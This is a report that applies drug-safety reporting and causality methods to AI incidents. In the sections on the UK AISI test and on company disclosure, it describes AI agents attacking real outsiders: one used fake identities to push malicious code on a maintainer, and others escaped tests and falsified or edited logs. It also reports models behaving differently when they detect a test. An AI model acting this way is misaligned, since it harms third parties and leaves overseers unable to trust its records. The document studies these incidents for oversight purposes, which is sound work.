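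With an odds ratio of 4.7, if 2% of untrained doctors would have filed a report, about 9% of trained ones would, so most would still file nothing. The effect also fades. For workshops, the odds ratio fell from 17 after four months to about 3 after sixteen. An Israeli trial, *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, used posters, lectures, online lessons and reminders at one medical centre. During the campaign, the odds of a report there were 74 times those at two comparison centres, but reporting then gradually declined. Four of the five pooled trials took place in Portugal and the fifth in Spain, so it is hard to say how well the results would apply elsewhere.

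Hazell and Shakir called in 2006 for research on internet forms and on direct reporting by patients, but the pooled trials tested neither. In the European Union, reports have risen since a change in the law took effect in 2012, mainly because members of the public sent in more non-serious ones, according to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*. These reports help show which side effects patients put up with at home, but they do little to make up for the missing reports of serious cases.

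Legally requiring doctors to report adverse drug reactions seems to achieve little by itself. The French hospital is one example, and *Reporting, Monitoring, and Handling of Adverse Drug Reactions in Australia* cites international studies in which fewer than 5% of reactions were reported, including in places where reporting was mandatory. An authority can hardly check whether each of several hundred thousand doctors recognised a rash as a drug reaction, but inspecting a few hundred companies is easier.

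Who reports also differs greatly between countries. Panajotovikj and Mestres give these shares, which leave out COVID-19 vaccine reports.

| | FAERS (United States) | JADER (Japan) | VigiBase (global) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from consumers | 53.4% | 7.4% | 41.2% |
| Reports from physicians | 25.0% | 70.5% | 39.7% |
| Reports from pharmacists | 7.2% | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Reports that give the patient's age | 60.4% | 90.8% | 76.6% |

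China is closer to Japan, with health facilities supplying 85.4% of its 1.68 million reports in 2020, according to *The effect of clinical pharmacists' intervention in adverse drug reaction reporting*. A Japanese physician can usually supply a diagnosis and test results, while an American patient may be the only person who knows that she stopped sleeping after changing tablets. If the United States has ten times as many reports of insomnia with some drug as Japan, the difference may be entirely due to who was asked to complain or felt entitled to.

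### Active surveillance

Even complete reporting would not give the rate of harm among users. Active surveillance can, because investigators follow everyone in a defined group of users and count the harms. The Japanese enrolment scheme works this way, but Ito and Narukawa note that it is very expensive and that such studies have led to few label changes.

The FDA's Sentinel system is cheaper per question because it reuses existing records. Congress called for such a system in 2007. Insurers and health systems arrange their records in a common layout and keep them on their own computers. When the FDA wants to know how often users of a drug suffer a certain harm, it sends each of them the same program. They run it and return the results, mostly as totals, so the FDA can count patients and harms without holding everyone's medical history.

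The blood thinner dabigatran shows why this helps. After its American launch in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding, far more than for warfarin, the older drug it was replacing. But doctors already knew that warfarin caused bleeding, and few reported it. When the FDA used Sentinel's pilot version to compare new users of each drug, those on dabigatran did not bleed more often. A later FDA study of older patients found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the gut, so the first comparison had not settled the question. Insurance records also miss anything that never led to a bill.

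Where nobody can follow patients, sales figures are a rough substitute. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, who work for an eye-drug manufacturer, divided reports by the number of daily doses sold and compared the result with a study that had actively looked for reactions (*Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, 2022).

Sentinel's design would suit rival governments sharing data on AI incidents better than VigiBase's in one respect, because they would need to exchange only totals. They could agree on a question, such as how many agents had made payments and how many had made one their user did not approve. Each government could then have its own developers run the count on their own logs. Someone would still have to check that the developers ran it honestly.

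### Self-driving cars, deepfakes and the missing denominator

For most AI systems, outsiders have neither a full count of incidents nor a measure of use. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much anyone can learn from press reports without these figures. They adapted their approach from epidemic monitoring, where officials have to act on late and incomplete case counts. They place each type of AI incident in one of six phases instead of estimating an exact risk.

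| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, which does not prove there were none |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents, few for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic and unmitigated | A steady, high rate that controls have not reduced |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
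| Rare and mitigated | Few and mild incidents, with working controls |

The first two phases might require only monitoring, while rapid expansion or an unmitigated endemic phase would justify an immediate investigation. To identify the phase, Abraham and colleagues correct the counts for late reporting, divide them by a measure of use, and adjust for media attention if necessary. Software then checks for shifts in their level and trend.

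Abraham and colleagues tried this on self-driving cars because California requires data they could check it against. Companies that test such cars on the state's roads must report collisions within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year, or face penalties. For press reports, they used 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated between July 2014 and February 2025.

The two records had little in common. From 2019 onwards, the press-derived series never showed more than four incidents a month, while California recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.12, where 1 would mean they moved in perfect step, and shifting one series by up to six months raised it only to 0.20. When the same rules assigned a phase to each month in both series, they agreed 15% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 10%. (The paper counts 85 shared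 months, but its stated dates span only 74, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

News of these incidents also arrived late, 170 days after the event on average. The delay curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted implies a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports must account for much of that average. A regulator could tolerate a 17-day delay, but not delays so long that the software has changed several times before an incident surfaces.

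Mileage data make it possible to calculate an incident rate, which a count alone cannot show. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of press-derived incidents stayed flat while incidents per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incidents are explained by more driving rather than worse driving. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data fit an unchanged risk about as well as a declining one. They give little support to the idea that the cars were becoming more dangerous.

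Because the software did so poorly on press reports, Abraham and colleagues want experts to decide the phase, with the statistics as one input. They tried this themselves by reading the articles, leaving out Tesla incidents, in which a human was supervising. They found three turning points: the first reported incident involving a Waymo car in California in February 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. By their account, their reading matched two of the most important shifts in the official collision record.

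This is a fair illustration of what experts can add, but it is a weak test. The readers knew the industry's history and already had the official data, and no independent panel tried the same exercise. As the paper acknowledges, the method detected companies entering and leaving the market but not changes in the risk per mile.

The second case study covers deepfakes, for which no official record exists. Abraham and colleagues used 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. To estimate use, they counted the "stars", or bookmarks, that programmers had given eight deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. After they adjusted for estimated use and for Google searches, the software detected a lasting rise from March 2022, about a year before the raw count rose sharply.

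The rise remained under many different settings, but that cannot show that stars track use, because a commercial app can have millions of users and no stars. The paper's explanation for the date is also shaky, because it links the date to two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, that came out only in 2023. The label also depended on judgement, since the six-phase rules put deepfakes in the "endemic and mitigated" phase, but the team chose "unmitigated" because no measure had been shown to reduce the underlying risk.

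Their better argument for experts is that a government can't tell from a phase whom to call. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its tests at once. But nobody can recall a free program that thousands of people have already copied.

General-purpose AI falls between these cases. Like self-driving cars, it has few large developers, and they know how much people use their products, but most governments do not require them to disclose this. Suppose an agent causes 20 reported incidents in one quarter and 40 in the next, after an update. If it carried out one million tasks in the first quarter and three million in the second, the rate of reported incidents fell by a third, from 20 per million tasks to about 13. Without the task counts, the agent would appear to have become twice as dangerous after the update.

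Agents' tasks are less comparable with one another than miles driven, since one may take five seconds and another ten hours. Usage figures would be more informative if they counted opportunities for a particular harm, such as payments made or files deleted, separately for each model version. Developers may regard these numbers as trade secrets, but rounded figures would be enough for an analyst to tell whether a risk has doubled.

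### When the company is the only witness

A doctor who reports a drug reaction is usually describing someone else's product, whereas an AI developer that reports an agent's escape from a test is describing its own failure and may be giving evidence to a regulator, a plaintiff or a competitor. Drug companies also have reasons to keep quiet, but a patient or pharmacist can report the same case directly, so a company that hides it may be found out. When an agent misbehaves inside its developer's network, there may be no outsider who could report it.

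Some developers disclose such cases anyway. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. This is evidence that a company will describe embarrassing failures in public, and other developers can learn from the cases what to look for. But most of the cases dated from May or June, so the public heard about them months later. After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, the government did not learn of it until September.

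Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the 19 cases it has published are nearly all of its cases or a small fraction. The number also doesn't show that its agents behave worse than those of a developer that has published two, which may have fewer users, weaker monitoring or a more cautious legal department. If customers and journalists treat the longer list as proof of a worse product, companies will have a reason to publish less.

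The training that led doctors to report more would do little to increase reporting by AI developers. Their security staff can already recognize incidents and know where to report them, but they may have been advised not to.

### User reports, outside evaluators and safe harbours

Of the three remedies that come up often, user reporting has the most direct evidence behind it. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose that anyone affected by an AI system should be able to report a bad experience with it. The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body would analyse the reports together, having decided in advance what pattern would make it act.

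Users notice AI failures that developers miss. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025, users complained online that the new version flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not foreseen the problem, and it withdrew the update about a week after release. In another case, clinicians' comments on software that writes up medical appointments revealed types of error that might affect patients' safety.

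Dai and colleagues point out that the ChatGPT case also depended on luck. The flattery affected almost everyone and produced funny screenshots. At about the same time, people on Reddit described relatives whose delusions had grown over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, but those accounts led to no comparable response. A formal reporting channel might have detected the slower problem, but Dai and colleagues know of no such public system for AI in mainstream use. They concede that organised groups could flood such a system with complaints, that too few people might report, and that a developer could ignore the results.

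How an agency uses the reports also matters. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues found no case in which the complaints, taken together, had led to enforcement or new law, although academics have found worrying trends in them. VAERS staff look for patterns across reports and have found several side effects that way. An AI office that answered every user but never analyzed the reports together would repeat the bureau's mistake.

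Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within an AI developer with access to its systems, could report events inside its network that users cannot. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations the following month. The evidence so far is limited but encouraging. METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report that October and, after seeing examples withheld from the public version, thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. However, both companies can redact some of what the evaluators publish, and both give them access voluntarily.

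Safe harbours address the fear of liability most directly but are the least supported by evidence from AI. Abraham and colleagues recommend legal protection for companies that disclose near misses, but they did not test whether it would produce more reports. Aviation's protected channels mostly cover individual pilots and controllers, and a company concerned about its share price may respond differently. A government that tried a safe harbour would also need a way to tell whether it worked, because a rise in reports could come from more candour, more use of AI or more accidents.

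Embedded evaluators could provide that check for AI, as intensive monitoring did for drugs. Suppose an evaluator draws a random sample of an agent's logs and finds 40 events that the company should have reported. If the company reported ten of them, its estimated reporting rate is about 25%, with a margin of error from roughly 14% to 40%. The evaluator could repeat the exercise a year after the safe harbour began. A government could also share that percentage with another government without revealing any individual incident.

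## Judging whether the product caused the harm

A man in his sixties vomited blood the night he took a new blood thinner. The drug may have caused the bleeding, or he may have had an ulcer that was about to bleed anyway. Causality assessment means judging how likely each explanation is, and assessors are seldom certain.

### The evidence in a single case

Assessors mostly rely on five kinds of evidence:

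- **Timing.** The event has to follow the drug after a plausible interval. A rash a week after the first dose of an antibiotic fits an allergy, but a tumour after a week does not fit anything the drug could have done.
- **Known pharmacology.** Blood thinners cause bleeding by the same mechanism that makes them useful, so the suspicion starts out strong.
- **Other causes.** The patient's illness, another medicine or an infection may explain the event equally well.
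- **Recovery on stopping.** Improvement after the last dose supports the suspicion, although many conditions get better by themselves.
- **Return on restarting.** If the event comes back with the drug, coincidence becomes much less likely. Doctors rarely restart a drug on purpose after a serious reaction, because it could kill the patient.

The statistician Austin Bradford Hill reduced the problem to one question, "is there any other way of explaining the set of facts before us", which De Pretis and Osimani (2019) quote in *New Insights in Computational Methods for Pharmacovigilance*. Hill, De Pretis and Osimani all write about whole populations. In De Pretis and Osimani's model, each finding raises or lowers the probability that a drug causes a harm, and a less reliable study changes it by less. The same reasoning works for one patient, but there is less evidence.

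### Two standard methods

UMC's method, the WHO-UMC system, has six categories. The assessor reads the whole case and chooses the category whose description fits best.

| Category | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no disease or other drug explains the event; plausible recovery on stopping; a specific, recognised kind of event; return on restarting, if necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable timing; other causes unlikely; reasonable recovery on stopping |
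| Possible | Reasonable timing, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event; information about stopping may be missing |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, and other causes are plausible |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more data or is still examining it |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or check it |

The Naranjo scale, which Cláudio Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981, replaces the assessor's overall impression with ten questions. The assessor adds up the points for the answers. A total of 9 or more is rated definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful. "Don't know" always scores 0.

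In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman takes a new antibiotic, and on the ninth day her skin turns yellow. Her liver enzymes are ten times the normal level. She has also taken a statin, a cholesterol drug that occasionally injures the liver, for four years without trouble. Her doctor stops both drugs, and her blood tests return to normal within three weeks. Tests for hepatitis viruses are negative. The antibiotic's label does not mention liver damage, and nobody has reported it with this drug before.

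Two assessors score the case against the antibiotic. They disagree only about the statin.

| Question | Yes | No | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Did the patient improve after stopping it or taking an antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 4. Did the event return on restarting? | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
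| 5. Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Did tests find the drug at a toxic concentration? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Did the severity change with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
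| Total | | | 3 (possible) | 6 (probable) |

Under the WHO-UMC system, assessor A would also choose "possible" and assessor B "probable". A points system therefore still requires judgement, but it shows where the two assessors differ.

The methods can also give different results. Suppose another doctor unknowingly prescribes the antibiotic alone a year later, and the jaundice returns. Both assessors would now rule out the statin and score the original episode at 8, which is still only "probable". Under the WHO-UMC system, they could call it "certain".

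### How well assessors agree

Naranjo and colleagues first had two physicians and four pharmacists judge 63 suspected reactions without the scale. Pairs of assessors chose the same category in 38% to 63% of cases. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. When they judged the same cases again with the scale, agreement rose to 83% to 92%, and kappa to 0.69 to 0.86.

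The scale's own designers produced that result. Also, two people who follow the same rule can agree and still be wrong, and there is usually no independent way to find out what caused a particular patient's reaction.

Later studies found weaker agreement where assessors or methods had less in common. Arimone and colleagues (2005) found a kappa of only about 0.2 among senior French experts who relied on their own judgement. Belhekar and colleagues (2014) applied both standard methods to about 900 reports in India and found a kappa of about 0.45 between them.

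Countries use different methods to judge causation. A 2008 review by Agbabiaka and colleagues counted 34 methods. French regional centres use a national method that scores the facts of the case, such as timing and symptoms, separately from what the medical literature contains about the drug. This avoids marking down a reaction just because it is new, since new reactions are the ones regulators most want to hear about. China has its own graded scale, close to the WHO-UMC one, while the FDA does not recommend a specific set of categories.

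### Language models as assessors

Experts need time to assess each case, and FAERS received more than two million reports in 2025. Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) tested a partly automated alternative in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*. MARCA uses four AI agents. One searches the literature, another checks the drug's label, a third separates objective signs from symptoms that only the patient can describe, and the last assesses the case as a whole.

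The test covered 215 FAERS reports containing 1,562 drug-event pairs. Assessments made with MARCA's help matched human experts' Naranjo category for 79.4% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.587. Two earlier studies with single language models reached 63.3% and 72.0% agreement, on different cases. In the study that reached 72.0%, agreement was 45.0% before the researchers adjusted a setting that controls how much the output varies.

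These percentages are less impressive than they look. The experts rated 867 of the pairs as doubtful, so an assessor who always answered "doubtful" would have matched them 55.5% of the time. A human, apparently the same junior assessor who had drafted the experts' scores, also converted the agents' written reasoning into points. Agreement was lowest (kappa 0.27) on the question about other causes, which had divided A and B. The scores on that question differed in 228 pairs, and the MARCA score was lower in 205 of them. The agents may have been too ready to accept other explanations, or the experts too reluctant to accept them.

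The study also points to gaps in the reports themselves. The experts classed ten pairs as probable and none as definite. Only 16 of the 1,562 pairs scored a point for the patient recovering after stopping the drug, and none scored for the reaction returning when the drug was restarted. Lopez and colleagues used models from 2025. Newer models would probably reason better, but they still could not supply dates missing from the reports.

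### Sharing a report before anyone settles the cause

Countries share reports while the cause is still in doubt, and the E2B format lets a report record disagreement about it. For each drug and event, a report can contain several causality assessments, with fields for who made each one, the method used and the result. The same report can include a manufacturer's assessment of "unrelated", a doctor's assessment of "probable" and a French centre's own score. They don't have to agree before the report enters the database.

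Recording who made each assessment, and by what method, matters even more for AI incidents than for drugs, because the parties will have more reason to disagree. A developer, its customer and two rival governments could each submit an assessment of the same event. With that information, a foreign agency could give less weight to the developer's opinion, or read only the assessments that used a method it trusts.

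### Translating the criteria

Each kind of drug evidence has an equivalent for an AI system, though some are weaker and one is potentially much stronger.

| Drug evidence | Equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Logs show that the system acted before the harm occurred | Clocks differ, and an agent may alter its own logs |
| Known pharmacology | The same model, or a close relative, has behaved this way before | Results may not carry over to a new version |
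| Other causes | A person, an attacker, another agent or an ordinary software fault did it | Several of these often act together |
| Recovery on stopping | The harm ends when someone suspends the agent or restores the old version | Stolen data stays stolen, and a human attacker may stop at the same time |
| Return on restarting | The behaviour recurs when investigators replay the situation | Models vary between runs, and the original conditions may be gone |

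Some of Naranjo's lesser questions also carry over. For example, giving an agent more permissions is a little like raising a dose.

Replay is potentially stronger than restarting a drug because nobody has to suffer. Investigators can run the same situation hundreds of times in a closed environment and change one factor at a time, much as Balendran and colleagues suggested for hospital software. In the invented refund case, the shop could present the same requests 100 times to model M 4.2 and 100 times to M 4.1. Suppose the new version pays the wrong person 30 times and the old one twice. The share of wrong payments that the update explains is then at least

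(30 − 2) ÷ 30 ≈ 93%

if chance had little effect on the two counts. No doctor could work this out for one patient.

A replay in which nothing goes wrong is much weaker evidence than one that reproduces the fault. If a fault appears once in 10,000 tasks, investigators would need about 30,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet an agent that performs 10 million tasks a day would produce that fault about 1,000 times a day.

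### The UK test incident and its replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run the most informative replays of a real incident so far. In July 2026 it was measuring how well seven models could solve hacking exercises on simulated networks. It had connected the models to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

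In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, so the attack was a near miss.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a character in the exercise, so it may have acted on a mistaken belief. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's study of the incident. They returned to the moment before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 statements to its working notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

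If a mistaken belief had been the whole cause, these corrections should have stopped the attack, but Mythos 5 continued in every replay that included all 16. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, with only about four corrections included, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. An explicit instruction not to attack had a much larger effect, although the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

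The replays also separated the effect of the model from the effect of the situation. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. In 100 new scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues then wrote, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. The incident was therefore not a fluke, and a different model would probably have behaved differently.

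The replays have other limitations. The researchers had removed some misleading words from the notes before they began, so even the unedited replay was not an exact copy of the original. Mythos 5 had acted outside the exercise in only nine of its 43 original runs, and because the replays started late in the sequence of events, they cannot show what first led it towards the attack. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of the scenario runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet.

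It is also hard to tell why newer Claude models behaved better. They more often detected that they were being tested, which may have changed their behaviour. AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement came from better training, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Replays alone also cannot show why a model has a tendency. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. One was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have one too. The bad reasons all supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too heavily, but they had no access to the training records and call their evidence indirect. They also relied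 on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what determined its actions.

Anthropic published its own assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. It confirms the count of nine runs out of 43. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), and AISI accepted that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour. Each had an interest in blaming the other but did not, which makes their shared findings more credible. However, they had exchanged findings and transcripts during the work, so the two assessments were not fully independent. AISI has given METR access to the transcripts for an independent review, the kind of outside check that Kara would make compulsory for serious incidents.

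### What has to survive for an investigation

AISI could replay the incident because it had the transcripts and could still run the model. An ordinary company may have neither. Its supplier may have retired the model, and the websites that the agent visited will have changed. To make a later replay possible, someone must keep:

- the exact model version, in a form that still runs
- the system prompt, tools, permissions and safeguards at the time
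- the full record of the agent's inputs and actions, including any summaries it made of its own work
- copies of the outside pages and messages it dealt with

At least one copy of the logs should be somewhere the agent cannot reach. OpenAI's agents falsified logs in the Hugging Face breach, and Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts to look harmless after someone publicly challenged its code. Victims and websites also tend to delete dangerous material quickly, which is right as long as they save a copy first.

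Anthropic's experience suggests that AI companies need to keep logs for more than six months. In July 2026, it searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). If Anthropic had deleted its logs after six months, it could not have found the January incident in them.

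Replaying an incident across borders is often difficult because few governments can run a foreign developer's private model, and the developer will not send them a copy. A Chinese agency investigating an attack by an American AI agent would have to ask the developer to run the replay or agree on an outside evaluator. The assessment should then name who ran the replay and who chose its conditions.

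### From an act to a model, and from a model to a cause

Investigators must establish that a model did something before they can ask why. A pill leaves a prescription and sometimes a trace in the blood, but an agent may leave only an account name and a network address. The people Mythos 5 invented could have looked like several strangers to the maintainer, and the agent had used an anonymity network. Other agents working on the same exercise then found and reused accounts it had left behind. An investigator must trace the account to the agent, then to whoever was running it, and then to the model. The person running it may have switched models halfway through, which only their records would show.

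Even when the record is complete, an incident rarely has a single cause. The developer trains the model, the deployer chooses its tools and limits, the user sets the task, and an attacker may insert instructions. Medicine has the same problem to a lesser degree, such as when a nurse gives a safe drug at ten times the right dose.

Dividing responsibility into percentages is misleading because several causes can each be necessary for the same harm. If an attack needed both an unsafe model and an open internet connection, removing either would have prevented all of it, so an assessor who gave them 50% each would understate both. Who should pay compensation or be punished is a separate question, which countries will answer under their own laws.

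Similar incidents can also have different causes. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguishes three causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of a closed test, Anthropic and Meta ran tests that someone had connected to the internet by accident, and AISI connected its test on purpose. Martin sees a lack of monitoring as the failure common to all of them. To show both these differences and what the models had in common, a database would have to record how each agent gained outside access as well as the fact that it attacked outsiders during a test.

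An assessment can also change. In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents more to faulty test arrangements than to the models' values, according to Forkast. By September, Anthropic had identified two recurring faults in the models: biased reasoning about whether they were on the real internet, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. The record should include both assessments, with their dates, because another country may have acted on the first.

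### A graded scale for AI cases

A causality scale for AI incidents should grade separate claims instead of giving the whole incident one score. One claim is that a particular system carried out the act, and others are that particular factors contributed to it. The grades could closely follow the WHO-UMC categories.

| Grade | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Established | Records that the system could not alter show it directly, or controlled replays do, and no other explanation fits |
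| Probable | The evidence points clearly one way, but has a known weakness |
| Possible | The claim fits the facts, but another explanation fits about as well |
| Unlikely | The evidence favours another explanation |
| Pending | Someone could still obtain the deciding evidence; the assessor sets a review date |
| Unassessable | The deciding evidence is lost, or its holder refuses to release it |

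For the last grade, the assessor should record whether the evidence has been lost or a company or government is withholding it, because the case could be reassessed later only if the evidence still exists.

Applied to the attack on the software project, the scale gives these results.

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 carried out the attack | Established | AISI has the transcripts, and GitHub, the site that hosts the project, confirmed that the agents' activity broke its rules |
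| Internet access contributed | Established | The model had no other route to the project |
| Mythos 5's own tendencies contributed | Probable | Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the same situation, but it may have recognised a test |
| The lack of an explicit ban contributed | Probable | A ban stopped the attack in 22 of 25 replays, but only in a simulation and alongside 16 corrections |
| Faulty task instructions contributed | Possible | They made the exercise look impossible in some runs, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions |
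| Switching off the filters contributed | Pending | Every replay also ran without them, so nobody has made the comparison |

A single Naranjo-style total would have hidden most of this. One assessor could correctly have blamed the model and another the test. Based on the table, an easy next step would be to repeat the replays with the filters on.

The grades are still open to argument. Someone who puts more trust in the comparison between models could call the third claim established, and Anthropic and AISI might disagree on that point. Assessors would need written examples of each grade, and governments should test the scale before they adopt it. They could have assessors in several countries grade the same 60 or so case files, first without the scale and then with it, as Naranjo and colleagues did, to see whether agreement improves.

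## Finding patterns in pooled reports, and who acts on them

Drug regulators can't study 44 million case reports one at a time, so they use statistics to choose which to read closely. Their main tool is disproportionality analysis, which tests whether people report an event with a product more often than expected from the rest of the database.

### The calculation

Suppose a database holds 200,000 reports, 2,000 of them about a new drug.

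| | Liver injury | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 197,000 | 198,000 |
| Total | 1,040 | 198,960 | 200,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides liver injury's share of the new drug's reports by its share of all other reports:

PRR = (40 ÷ 2,000) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 198,000) ≈ 4.0

A common rule is to flag a drug-event pair if its proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is above 2 and there are at least three reports of it. *Adverse events of hepatic anti-fibrotic agents* applies this rule to the WHO programme's public data.

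UMC's measure, the information component (IC), starts from the number of reports expected to mention both the drug and the event if the two were unrelated. Liver injury appears in 1,040 of the 200,000 reports, so the drug's 2,000 reports should include about 10.4 cases.

IC = log₂((observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)) = log₂(40.5 ÷ 10.9) ≈ 1.9

An IC of 0 means that the number of reports matches expectation, and each additional point means that the ratio of observed to expected reports roughly doubles. Adding 0.5 to both counts keeps very small numbers from producing huge scores. A single report where 0.01 was expected is 100 times the expectation, but its IC is only about 1.6.

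Analysts usually also require the lower end of the IC's 95% interval, called IC025, to be above zero. *Cardiovascular toxicity profiles of immune checkpoint inhibitors with or without angiogenesis inhibitors* gives a standard approximation:

IC025 = IC − 3.3 ÷ (observed + 0.5)^0.5 − 2 ÷ (observed + 0.5)^1.5

This comes to about 1.4 for the new drug, which passes, and −2.2 for the single report, which fails. Under this formula, a pair needs at least three reports to pass, however rare the event.

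Regulators don't all use the same statistic. The British regulator, the MHRA, lists three in current use. It shares one with the FDA, another is used at the Dutch centre and in EudraVigilance, and UMC uses the third. The choice of statistic matters less than where an analyst sets the threshold.

### Why a high score is not a high risk

The PRR compares shares of reports without counting how many people took the drug, so a PRR of 4 does not mean that the drug makes liver injury four times as likely. Suppose a television programme links the same drug to headaches, and 6,000 users report one. Liver injury now accounts for 40 of 8,000 reports, and the PRR falls to about 1.0, even though the drug's risk to the liver has not changed.

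Publicity can also push reports above the expected number. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025) collected examples from VigiBase in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*. The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does not cause autism, but in 1999, after a fraudulent study had linked the two, the database showed 42 reports of autism with the vaccine against 0.4 expected.

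Duplicates also inflate the count, and so do reports about different patients that share an origin. The cancer drug docetaxel had 886 reports of anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, against 101 expected. Most arrived in 2018 and 2019, and 95% listed the same seven complaints, probably because they came from a single lawsuit. Excluding the reports that listed all seven left 67, against 97 expected.

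A large number of reports about one product can hide a problem with another, which analysts call masking. If a scandal added 9,000 reports of liver injury from an old painkiller to the table above, the expected number for the new drug would rise from 10.4 to about 96, and its 40 reports would look reassuringly low. Reports about statins similarly masked an excess of reports linking the antidepressant venlafaxine to rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle. Statins are known to cause rhabdomyolysis and account for 43% of all reports of it in VigiBase. With the statin reports included, the venlafaxine excess did not appear until 2010. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed them, it appeared in 2003.

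COVID-19 vaccines caused the largest such flood. They account for 13.9% of all reports in VigiBase and nearly half of those that arrived in 2021, according to Panajotovikj and Mestres. In *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection*, Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres (2023) examined the 25 events whose share of reports had risen most. VigiBase lost an average of 40% of its statistical flags for these events. Across VigiBase, FAERS and the Japanese database combined, including the vaccine reports reduced the number of drugs flagged for headache from 387 to 221. FAERS lost no flags for the 25 events because American vaccine reports go to VAERS.

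These were statistical flags, and many would have turned out to be false alarms. The losses were also concentrated, and the typical event among the 919 in the study lost no flags. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* cites earlier research that found serious masking to be uncommon in large databases and mainly a problem for rarely reported events. Headache, one of the most common complaints, is an exception. Analysts can avoid most of the masking by analysing vaccines separately, as the MHRA does.

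Differences between patients can mislead too. VigiBase has 167 reports of stroke with insulin, compared with 114 expected, but diabetes itself raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that gave diabetes as the reason for treatment, 81 were of stroke with insulin, compared with 166 expected.

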